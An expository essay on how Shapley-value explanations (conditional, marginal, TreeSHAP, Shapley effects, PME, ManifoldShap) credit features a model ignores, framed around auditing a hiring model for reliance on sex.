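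For this man, the credit to an ignored feature hides half of the model's reliance on sex. The retraining check would miss all of it. If the company trained a new model to reproduce these decisions from lifting ability alone, his score would not change, because all the good lifters are men and the best prediction for a good lifter would therefore be 1.

The figure of one half is specific to this applicant, though. Across all ten applicants, the mean absolute credit to sex is 0.17 in the conditional version and 0.18 in the marginal one, so a global chart of the conditional values would show almost all of the model's reliance on sex.

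When the marginal calculation marks the woman as a good lifter, it runs the model on a kind of applicant who never appears in the population. The model still returns a definite output, but researchers disagree about whether explanations should depend on such cases.

### What common software computes

Most auditors will use a package instead of implementing these formulas themselves. The open-source SHAP package includes KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and TreeSHAP, which works with decision trees and models that combine many of them. A decision tree sends each person through a series of splits, each of which tests one feature.

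| Method | What replaces an absent feature | Credit if no tree splits on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Values from background data (marginal) | Zero, apart from sampling noise |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Values from background data (marginal) | Exactly zero |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Training counts stored in the tree | Exactly zero |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that matches the person's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. A feature that no tree splits on never affects this procedure, so it is a null player.

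That zero is surprising, because Merrick and Taly list TreeSHAP among the conditional methods, and Chen and colleagues describe the path-dependent mode as an approximation to the conditional version. The men-only model shows how rough the approximation can be. Suppose that model is a tree with a single split on sex. When only lifting ability is present, the algorithm follows both branches, weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and gets 0.9. The man who lifts well therefore gets 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting ability, as in the marginal version.

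A tree that splits on lifting ability first and then on sex in both branches gives every applicant the same score as the single-split tree. But when only lifting ability is present, path-dependent TreeSHAP goes down the good-lifter branch, where all five training examples are men, and gets 1. Sex and lifting ability then get 0.05 each, so a feature that doesn't affect the score has half the credit because of how the tree is structured. Interventional TreeSHAP gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0 for both trees.

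A training algorithm would be unlikely to grow the second tree from these ten applicants, since that tree splits a branch containing only men. But the problem also arises in less contrived cases. Filom and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well. For a substantial share of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree. They also show that path-dependent TreeSHAP values need not approach either the marginal or the conditional values, even with very large datasets. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives two equivalent trees in which the same feature gets scores of opposite sign.

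By default, TreeSHAP uses the interventional mode if the auditor supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise, according to SHAP's documentation. This "auto" setting arrived in version 0.47 (March 2025), and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no later change to it up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026). Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode by default. Two auditors could therefore run the default settings on the same model and report different quantities.

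When a tree model never received sex as an input, neither package's default tree method will give sex the credit it can get in the conditional version. An auditor who wants to see that credit has to choose a conditional method, such as the modified KernelSHAP of Aas, Jullum and Løland, or cohort Shapley, which averages scores over people similar to the person under study.

By default, KernelSHAP evaluates the model on 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature, which is enough to cover every subset for up to eleven features. With more features it has to sample, so an ignored feature can get a small score by chance. A second default matters more for zeros. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP has selected only the top ten features for each explanation since version 0.47. In a model with thirty inputs, the other twenty get zero even if the model uses them. If race is one of those twenty,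 its zero doesn't show whether the model ignores race. An auditor can avoid this by raising the limit to the full number of features.

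## How much credit an ignored feature receives

When a model never receives sex as an input, conditional Shapley values usually still give it some credit. The amount depends mainly on how well sex predicts the model's output and on how many other columns carry the same information. We can calculate the amount exactly for a few simple models.

### One used feature and one ignored feature

Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=\beta x_1$, which multiplies the first feature by a weight $\beta$ and ignores the second. Suppose the two features have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ should then expect $x_1$ to be $\rho x_2$, so the conditional game has these values:

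$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=\beta x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=\beta\rho x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=\beta x_1$$

If $x_2$ joins first, the expected output moves from 0 to $\beta\rho x_2$. If it joins second, nothing changes, because $x_1$ already determines the output. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\phi_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_1=\beta x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho x_2$$

The ignored feature's credit depends on the person's value of $x_2$ but not on $x_1$. This is why the ignored feature in Gevaert and Saeys's example got credit at an input where the output equalled its average.

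For one person, the ignored feature's credit is directly proportional to the correlation. A global chart averages absolute credits over everyone, and there the ignored feature's bar, relative to the used feature's, grows faster than in proportion to the correlation. Across the population, $\phi_2$ has standard deviation $|\beta\rho|/2$ and $\phi_1$ has standard deviation $|\beta|\sqrt{1-3\rho^2/4}$. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, so the bars have the same ratio as the standard deviations, $|\rho|/\sqrt{4-3\rho^2}$.

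| Correlation $\rho$ | Credit to the ignored feature when $\beta x_2=1$ | Ignored feature's share of the two bars combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 21.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 30.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 41.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 49.0% |

The factor of one half doesn't depend on the Gaussian distribution or on the model being linear. With one used and one ignored feature, the same two orders always give

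$$\phi_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_2=x_2]-E[f(X)]\bigr)$$

If the ignored feature is sex, an auditor could compute the credit it receives for a woman without Shapley software, from the model's average score among women and its average score overall. The credit reflects a difference in scores between groups, which may well matter legally, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the sex column.

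### Exact copies

With more than two features, the ignored ones can take more than half of the credit. Suppose the data contain $m$ ignored features and each is an exact copy of $x_1$. Any one of the $m+1$ features is then enough to know the output. Whichever joins first takes the full $\beta x_1$ and the rest get nothing. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets $\beta x_1/(m+1)$, and the ignored copies together take

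$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the credit. One copy takes half, three copies take 75% and nine take 90%.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, prove that two features have equal Shapley values whenever each determines the other, even if their values differ, as with a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Their proof concerns shares of variance, but it also applies to single predictions because it relies on the fact that knowing either feature gives the same expected output. In their most extreme example, $f=10^6x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$ always equals $10^6x_2$. The first term is a trillion times the size of the second, yet the two features get equal credit. Owen and Prieur call this "quite reasonable", since $f$ can be written as a function of either feature alone.

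That defence works if we want to know which features predict the output, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know which column the software reads. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that when features are perfectly correlated, the data aren't enough to determine which have nonzero coefficients. To find out which one the software reads, an auditor has to change one column while holding the others fixed.

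Copies also reduce the credit given to a feature the model does use. Suppose a model decides on sex alone, and the applicant file also has columns for title (Mr or Ms) and pronouns, both of which match sex exactly. Sex then gets only a third of the credit. A firm could make a prohibited attribute look less important by adding redundant columns to the file it gives the auditor.

### Shapley effects and "Shapley's joke"

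Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study which uncertain inputs drive the output of a numerical model, have met the same problem. They usually want to explain the variance of the output over a whole population instead of one prediction, so they use a different value function:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

This is the share of the output's variance that the features in $S$ can predict. The Shapley values of this game are called Shapley effects. They sum to 1, and none is negative because adding a feature to a set can't reduce the variance the set predicts.

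For the model $f=\beta x_1$, the used feature explains all of the variance, and the ignored feature alone explains $\rho^2$ of it. The ignored feature adds $\rho^2$ when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its Shapley effect is the average, $\rho^2/2$, and the used feature's is $1-\rho^2/2$. Iooss and Prieur derive this result in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) and conclude that an input can have a nonzero effect without being in the model. In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues call this "Shapley's joke", a name they take from earlier work.

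Because $\rho$ is squared, weak correlations count for much less in shares of variance than in a chart of average absolute credits. At a correlation of 0.1, the ignored feature receives 0.5% of the variance but 4.8% of the combined length of the bars. At 0.9, it receives 40.5% and 41.8%. In the model that hires every man, lifting ability receives 5.6% of the variance, though its bar was nearly a third as long as the bar for sex. Two auditors using the same conditional distributions could therefore disagree about whether an ignored feature's credit is negligible.

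Many weak proxies can still add up. Suppose there are $m$ ignored features, each equal to $\rho x_1$ plus its own independent noise, scaled to have variance 1. If $k$ of them have already joined, they leave a fraction $(1-\rho^2)/(1+(k-1)\rho^2)$ of the variance unpredicted, and the used feature takes all of it when it arrives. It is equally likely to arrive after any number of them from 0 to $m$, so its Shapley effect is

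$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho^2}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a single ignored feature receives credit for 12.5% of the variance, but nine of them together receive credit for 52%. In a dataset with dozens of loosely related columns, Shapley attributions could therefore give most of the credit to features the model never uses.

Herin and colleagues use the model $x_1+x_2$ with an ignored third feature that has correlation $\rho$ with the first, and the ignored feature gets $\rho^2/4$ of the credit. Cho and Joseph give the third feature a coefficient of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.9, and its Shapley effect is 0.2028. Setting the coefficient to zero would give 0.2025, so nearly all of this credit comes from the correlation.

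In another test, Herin and colleagues added an ignored fourth input to the Ishigami function, a standard test case, and correlated it with the first input. As the correlation approached 1 or −1, the ignored input's share rose to match the first input's. The third input's share also changed, although that input was independent of the ignored one, because it interacts with the first input in the formula. An ignored feature can therefore distort the credit given to features that are statistically independent of it.

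Two older measures, called Sobol' indices, help to show what the Shapley effect combines. The first-order index is the share of variance that a feature can predict alone. The total index is the share that remains unpredictable when all the *other* features are known. Iooss and Prieur calculate both for the model that uses only $x_1$:

| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
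|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (used) | $1$ | $1-\rho^2$ | $1-\rho^2/2$ |
| $x_2$ (ignored) | $\rho^2$ | $0$ | $\rho^2/2$ |

With two features, the Shapley effect is the average of the two indices. An auditor who sees both indices, rather than only their average, can tell that $x_2$ carries information about the output but isn't needed to calculate it. However, a total index of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Cho and Joseph note that if a model adds two perfectly correlated features, both have a total index of zero because each makes the other redundant.

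### The exclusion property

Shapley effects lack what statisticians who measure the importance of variables in linear regression call the exclusion property. A measure has this property if it gives zero importance to every feature with a coefficient of zero. The property is the Dummy axiom restricted to linear models.

The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, doesn't have this property. LMG is the Shapley value applied to $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains. In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) show how LMG divides the variance explained by two features. Only the first feature can explain part $a$, only the second can explain part $c$, and either can explain part $b$. LMG gives the first feature $a+b/2$ and the second $c+b/2$. If the second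 feature has a coefficient of zero, then $c=0$, but the feature still gets $b/2$. In a regression without noise, that is $\rho^2/2$ again.

Feldman proposed a measure in 2005 that does satisfy the exclusion property, called proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). Herin and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear models as proportional marginal effects (PME). With two features that aren't exact copies, PME divides the variance in proportion to their total indices $T_1$ and $T_2$:

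$$\mathrm{PME}_1=\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2},\qquad \mathrm{PME}_2=\frac{T_2}{T_1+T_2}$$

An ignored feature has a total index of zero, so it gets no credit. With more features, PME still averages over orders, but it starts with every feature present, removes them one at a time, and credits each with the predictable variance lost when it is removed. It gives more weight to orders in which the early removals lose little variance. Removing an ignored feature loses none while the feature it tracks is still present, so the orders that remove the ignored feature first get all the weight.

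Suppose a linear model puts weights of 2 and 1 on two features with equal variance. PME gives them 80% and 20% of the credit unless they are perfectly correlated. Shapley effects give the same split when the features are independent, but 53% and 47% when their correlation is 0.9.

Herin and colleagues prove that PME gives zero to every ignored feature and a positive share to every other feature, as long as no feature is an exact function of the others. This property seems useful for auditing, but the positive shares can be very uneven in published comparisons of PME and Shapley effects. Herin and colleagues applied both measures to a simulated robot arm with four segments. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, applied them to a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in France.

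| Model and feature | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$, ignored feature with correlation 0.9 to $x_1$ | 20.25% | 0% |
| $x_1+x_2+0.001x_3$, same correlation, share of $x_3$ | 20.28% | 0.00005% |
| Robot arm, length of first segment | 35.4% | 48% |
| Robot arm, length of second segment | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Robot arm, angle of second segment | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| COVID-19 total cases, chance of mild or no symptoms | 31.68% | 88.35% |
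| COVID-19 total cases, undetected infections at the start | 6.76% | 0.00005% |

The number of undetected infections at the start, in the last row, has a PME of practically zero, even though it survived an earlier screen that removed inputs without influence. This should worry an auditor, because if the input were race, a reader would probably conclude that the model ignored it. Both COVID-19 columns are estimates from a sample of 5,000 rows, so some of the difference may be error, but PME shrinks the credit of weak features by design. In the two-feature linear model, a feature with a tenth of the other's weight gets about 1% of the credit.

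PME also can't identify an ignored feature that is an exact copy of one the model uses. At a correlation of 0.999, the ignored feature gets no credit, but an exact copy gets half, because PME gives interchangeable columns equal credit. The Shapley effect approaches one half smoothly as the correlation approaches one. An auditor whose file contains both age and date of birth therefore can't rely on PME to show which one the model uses.

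The other drawback of exclusion is that it removes credit for indirect influence along with spurious credit. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) argues that LMG suits questions about explanation because it can credit a variable that affects the outcome only through another variable in the regression. PMVD gives such a variable no credit because its coefficient is zero. If sex affects strength and strength affects hiring, an auditor may want to count that indirect effect, but a measure with the exclusion property will leave it out.

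Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both the Shapley effect and the PME. If a feature's Shapley effect is positive and its PME is zero, the model ignores that feature but uses something related to it. I think this is the best use of PME in an audit, since an auditor couldn't learn this from either number alone.

### Errors in the estimates

The results so far use exact conditional distributions, which an auditor with real data can only estimate.

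Matching, the simplest method, can fail completely. When all of a person's values are unique in the data, each column acts as an exact copy of every other, so all features get equal credit, as Sundararajan and Najmi observed. In their diabetes model, the seven ignored features would together receive 70% of the credit for such a patient, regardless of how the features actually depend on one another.

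A column for sex has only a few distinct values, so the average score among women is easy to estimate. The average is harder to estimate when sex is added after several other features, because few people will match on age, income and postcode, and fewer still on sex as well. The estimate can therefore jump when sex is added, even if the model never uses it.

Using nearest neighbours instead of exact matches helps, but the remaining errors can be larger than the quantity being estimated. Foucault and colleagues analysed a model that calculates radiation doses from CT scans. For the dose to the brain in head scans, they estimated a Shapley effect of −0.2% for gender. An exact Shapley effect cannot be negative, and they attribute the result to approximation error in the nearest-neighbour method. The PME estimate for gender was 3.7%.

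Estimates of PME are especially unstable when the output is noisy. Cho and Joseph tested the standard nearest-neighbour estimator on a formula that uses five inputs and ignores five proxies. At a correlation of 0.9, its average relative error was 0.748 with 100 observations and 0.843 with 500, where 0 means every share is correct. Some of its estimates were negative. Their method, PRIME, first selects the features that seem to matter, then computes PME for those and sets the rest to zero. Its errors in the same tests were 0.103 with 100 observations and 0.045 with 500.

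However, a zero from PRIME does not prove that the model ignores a feature. A feature gets zero if the selection step drops it, which could happen because its effect is too weak to detect in the sample. PRIME also works only for continuous outputs, so an auditor could apply it to a risk score but not to a yes-or-no decision.

Cho and Joseph also fitted boosted decision trees to the same kind of data and found that SHAP gave credit to proxies that were absent from the formula that generated the data. The fitted trees' use of the proxies probably explains this credit, which Cho and Joseph present as a disadvantage of Shapley-based measures. They used path-dependent TreeSHAP, which gives exactly zero to any feature that no tree splits on, so the trees must have split on the proxies. An auditor is examining the fitted model, so the credit would be a correct warning.

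### Newer estimators

One way to estimate $v(S)$ is to train a separate regression for each set of features $S$ to predict the model's output from those features alone. This tends to be the most accurate approach, but 14 features have 16,384 subsets.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the retraining by using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and predicts from it without further training, so the same network can be used for every set of features.

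Olsen and Christensen first ran tests on simulated data with eight Gaussian features, where they could calculate the true Shapley values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed Gaussian data did better still, but only because the assumption was true. They became notably worse when the researchers switched to a different distribution. An auditor with real applicant data won't know whether the Gaussian assumption holds.

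For real data the true values are unknown, so they compared each estimated $v(S)$ with the model's actual prediction and averaged the squared differences. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimator wouldn't reach zero, because a few features can't fully determine the prediction. These are some of the results:

| Data | Assuming independence | TabPFN | Best tree-based regression |
|---|---|---|---|
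| Abalone, 7 continuous features | 8.679 | 1.135–1.138 | 1.190 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.196 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.135 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.145 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.071 |
| Adult income, 14 features | 0.041 | 0.029–0.030 | 0.026 |

The abalone measurements have an average absolute correlation of 0.89, so assuming independence unsurprisingly does very badly there. On a version of that dataset with an eighth feature, TabPFN also cut the running time from about 12 hours with the previous best method to 4 minutes, although it ran on a faster kind of processor.

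The wine result is much weaker. TabPFN's error is about twice that of a random forest estimator, and some versions do no better than assuming independence, though Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than the tree-based methods. The model being explained was also a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN does best when the output changes smoothly. Many credit and hiring models are built from trees, so an auditor should try a tree-based estimator too.

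None of these figures measures false credit to an ignored feature, because the formula behind the simulated data included all eight features and the errors are averages over all of them. As a rough check, an auditor can add a randomly shuffled copy of the sex column to the data. The copy's exact conditional score is zero, so any score it receives is estimation error. If the real sex column scores no higher than several shuffled copies, its credit may also be only estimation error.

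## Whether to break the dependence between features

Better estimates would remove the random error from conditional Shapley values, but features the model ignores would still get credit. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the conditional version the wrong tool. They dispute whether an explanation should keep the statistical relationship between present and absent features, as the conditional version does, or break it, as the marginal version does.

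### The causal argument for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the best-known defence of the marginal version, in four steps.

1. A model's inputs cause its output. This is a claim about the software only. In the world outside the computer, the thing the model predicts may well cause the features.
2. A person's attributes are distinct from the values fed to the model. The two usually match, but an auditor can enter "man" in the sex field for an applicant who is a woman. The input changes and her sex doesn't.
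3. Setting one input leaves the others at their natural distribution. An auditor who *observes* that an applicant is a woman should also expect her to lift less. If the auditor *sets* the sex field to "woman" for everyone, nobody's recorded lifting ability changes.
4. The expected output after setting some inputs is therefore the marginal expectation. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, "do" marks values that someone has set:

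$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Because of the second step, nobody needs to know how sex, strength and other attributes affect one another in the world. The only causal fact needed is that the inputs determine the output.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third describes how software receives its inputs. But the argument also needs the premise that a feature's score should measure the effect of setting its input. Someone who wants the score to measure what a feature reveals about the output can accept all four steps and still prefer conditional values.

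Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's marginal approximation is correct and the conditional definition it was meant to approximate is wrong. If they are right, methods that follow the conditional definition more closely make the attributions worse.

### Two bits that always match

The main example is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The two features always match, and (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely. The model outputs 1 for the input (1,1), and its average output is 1/2.

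| Features present | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional game, $x_2$ adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it gets 1/4, the same as $x_1$. In the marginal game, $x_2$ never adds anything, and $x_1$ gets the full 1/2.

A second model, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, makes the advantage of the marginal answer less clear. Since the two bits always match, $f$ and $g$ give the same output in every case that can occur, so records of real cases can't show which model a firm is running. Conditional values are 1/4 for each bit in both models. Marginal values give the whole 1/2 to the bit the model uses, but to compute them an auditor has to run the model on (0,1) or (1,0), inputs that never occur.

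### Applicants who cannot occur

The main objection to marginal values is that they can depend on impossible inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data* that mixing values from different people can create someone who graduated from high school before being born, or who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data of a person who has never married and is also a husband.

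Marginal Shapley values break the dependence between features, so they can draw on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur. The model never saw these combinations in training, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Those outputs never affect anyone, yet they can change the explanations given to real people. Mase and colleagues use a function of three yes-or-no features that returns 1 for the combination (1,1,0) and 0 for everything else. Suppose (1,1,0) is impossible and the other seven combinations are equally common. The function then returns 0 in every real case, so there is nothing to explain. But for the case (0,0,0), the marginal Shapley values of the three features are −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21.

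A developer can also create impossible inputs by adding calculated columns. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If any one of the three is replaced alone, the third almost always stops being the product of the other two. An auditor can avoid this particular problem by treating the calculation as part of the model and attributing the output only to the two original features.

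That fix doesn't help when the features come from separate measurements. It is also often unclear whether a combination of feature values is impossible or just missing from the data. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to say exactly which combinations can occur.

Readers may not notice when an explanation relies on unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several Shapley variants in a study with analysts, who rated the product of marginals as the clearest. That version draws each absent feature separately, so it produces even more unrealistic inputs than the ordinary marginal version.

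### The case for conditional values

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland instead say that $v(S)$ should resemble the model's output for a person when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is then the natural choice because it minimizes expected squared error. Aas and colleagues regard marginal values as an approximation that can be very wrong, since real features are rarely independent.

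Conditional and marginal Shapley values can differ greatly. In one study, a model predicted mortgage default from 28 features of bank customers' transactions. For one customer, one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the study's conditional method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP, which uses marginal values.

Janzing and colleagues would reply that the best guess from partial knowledge describes an observer who can't see all the inputs, whereas the model always receives all of them. An auditor who wants to know what the software does with the sex field doesn't need to know what an observer could infer from it.

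Both sides also report experiments, but most of these measure accuracy against the definition that side already favors. Aas, Jullum and Løland simulated ten dependent features and measured error against exact conditional values. The average error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 0.199 for their best method. The tenth feature had no influence on the simulated outcome, yet the conditional values give it credit, so a method loses accuracy by giving it none. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found that marginal values were more accurate. Their standard was each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Mase and colleagues are right that comparing algorithms can't settle which definition to use.

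Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) ran a more informative experiment in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because the way they built the data determines which features a good explanation should credit. They simulated 10,000 cases, each with 20 features that were normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of explanations when the data had little noise and for two thirds when it had the most. Conditional values failed far less often.

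The marginal version failed because mixing values from different cases creates new outliers, which the model then flags. Its scores accurately describe how the model responds to those mixtures, but they don't explain well why it flagged a particular case. An auditor of a fraud detector should expect the same problem, since fraud detectors also flag unusual combinations of values.

### Two hiring rules that agree on every applicant

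Suppose an auditor of the moving company has to distinguish a rule that hires only men who lift well from one that hires anyone who lifts well. In Merrick and Taly's ten-applicant population, every good lifter is a man, so both rules hire the same five people.

Conditional values can't tell the rules apart. They average a model's outputs over real applicants only, so two models with the same output for every real applicant have the same $v(S)$ for every set $S$. Marginal values do differ:

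| Applicant | Rule | Conditional: sex, lifting | Marginal: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, lifts well | Men who lift well | 0.028, 0.472 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Man, lifts well | Whoever lifts well | 0.028, 0.472 | 0, 0.50 |
| Woman, does not lift well | Men who lift well | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Woman, does not lift well | Whoever lifts well | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.50 |

For the man, the whole difference comes from one made-up applicant. When only lifting ability is present, the marginal calculation marks all ten applicants as good lifters, including the woman. The first rule still rejects her and the second hires her, so $v$ is 0.9 for the first rule and 1 for the second. The difference is larger for the woman because, when only her sex is present, half of the made-up applicants are women who lift well, and the two rules disagree about all of them.

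An auditor cannot say that the first rule uses sex without referring to women who lift well. The obvious test is to compare two applicants who differ only in sex. If both are poor lifters, both rules reject them. If both are good lifters, the first rule accepts only the man, but the data contain no women who lift well. So any definition of "use" based only on combinations in the data must give the same answer for both rules, even though the first explicitly requires applicants to be men.

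Frye and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a model's formula can mislead, because many formulas behave identically on real data. If sex can be calculated exactly from the other features, a developer can replace the sex input with that calculation. The new model doesn't use sex as an input, so its marginal value for sex is zero, but it gives every real person the same output as before.

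Their argument is convincing for combinations that are impossible. If an applicant's title (Mr or Ms) always matches their sex, it makes no difference whether a model reads the title or the sex field, and a zero for sex is not reassuring. But the two hiring rules differ on a combination that is possible. Some women lift well, and one might apply tomorrow. The first rule would reject her and the second would hire her. An auditor who ignores this difference because the first ten applicants include no such woman is ignoring how the company would treat one who applied.

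If the company trained its model on these ten applicants instead of writing a rule by hand, both rules would fit the data equally well, so the model's treatment of women who lift well would depend on arbitrary details of the training method. It would be wrong to say that the model had learned to discriminate against these women, but its output would still determine what happened to the first one who applied.

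The rules are easier to tell apart once a woman who lifts well applies. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants: 500 men who lift well, 400 men who don't, 99 women who don't and one woman who does. For a man who lifts well, the conditional value for sex is still nearly the same under both rules, at 0.029 and 0.027. For the woman who lifts well, it is −0.75 under the rule that requires men and −0.25 under the other. This difference would not be visible in a global average, so an auditor should individually check the scores of people with rare combinations of features.

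Frye and colleagues also built a similar pair of models from census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. Both versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The global marginal value for sex fell to zero after the further training, but the conditional values were similar for both versions. Frye and colleagues take this as evidence that marginal values can hide a dependence on sex. That is probably right for most of these people, but an auditor would want to know who the other 1.5% are, because the penalty may have changed the predictions that depended most directly on sex.

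### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 and see it as a reason to distrust Shapley explanations in general. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that marginal values are right for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world through a model. They support each claim with an experiment.

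The first uses loans from Lending Club. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one at a time with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because, in such a model, the change from replacing a feature with its average is the same size as the feature's marginal Shapley value. The result shows that marginal values are good for finding the inputs that move the score, but not that an applicant could change one of those inputs without changing the others.

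The second uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also credit genes that the regression left out. But marginal values worked about as well when they switched to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours.

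The distinction is useful, but neither label is quite accurate. Conditional values describe the model's outputs, so they are true to the data only if the model is. Frye and colleagues show that when the model's predicted probabilities are correct, conditional values measure how well features predict the real outcome. This may not hold for a biased model. If a company hires every man, lifting ability gets conditional credit because it helps predict whom the company hires, but that credit doesn't show who would be good at the job.

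Marginal values also depend on the data. Under the rule that hires men who lift well, if no women lift well, a successful man's marginal credit for sex is half the share of women among the applicants. His credit is 0.05 when women are 10% of applicants and 0.25 when they are 50%, although the rule is the same.

An auditor may need both marginal and conditional values. To find out whether software reads the sex field, the auditor needs marginal values, and Chen and colleagues say most uses of explainable AI need them too. But they also note that a model can depend implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, and that conditional values can help detect this. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find substitutes for the missing feature.

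### Restricting marginal values to plausible inputs

Several researchers have looked for a value function that measures the effect of setting inputs without using impossible ones. The two-bit example shows that no method can meet three conditions at once: it uses only the model's outputs for cases that can occur, its scores add up to the 1/2 being explained, and it gives zero to every feature the model ignores. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same outputs in every case that can occur, so the first condition requires them to get the same scores. The first model ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores $x_1$, so the third condition makes both features' scores zero, and they add up to 0 instead of 1/2.

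Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Two of them had helped to write the causal argument for marginal values. Their method mixes values from different people, as the marginal version does, but discards any mixture outside a chosen region $Z$ of plausible inputs:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z]$$

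In practice, a second model is trained to detect implausible mixtures. Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two features had a correlation of 0.85. The marginal version ranked $x_1$ as more important than $x_2$ for all 500 test cases, ManifoldShap for 96% and the conditional version for fewer than 70%. The researchers then changed the model's outputs outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal version ranked $x_2$ first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

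ManifoldShap does worse on the moving company if $Z$ contains only the three kinds of applicant who occur. For the model that hires every man, it gives a man who lifts well 0.05 for lifting ability, which the model ignores. This is the same as the conditional value. For the rule that hires whoever lifts well, it attributes half of the woman's rejection to her sex. For a man hired under the rule that requires men, it gives sex zero, because it has discarded the one made-up applicant who would show that sex matters.

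Taufiq and colleagues do prove that an ignored feature gets zero under certain conditions, mainly that $Z$ contains every combination of the feature values that appear in it separately. The moving company's region does not meet this condition because it includes women and good lifters but no women who lift well. The guarantee therefore does not apply when $Z$ was restricted to exclude an impossible combination like this one. Taufiq and colleagues reply that a zero could also mislead, since another model might use the feature and still give the same outputs everywhere in $Z$. Frye and colleagues defend conditional values with the same reasoning.

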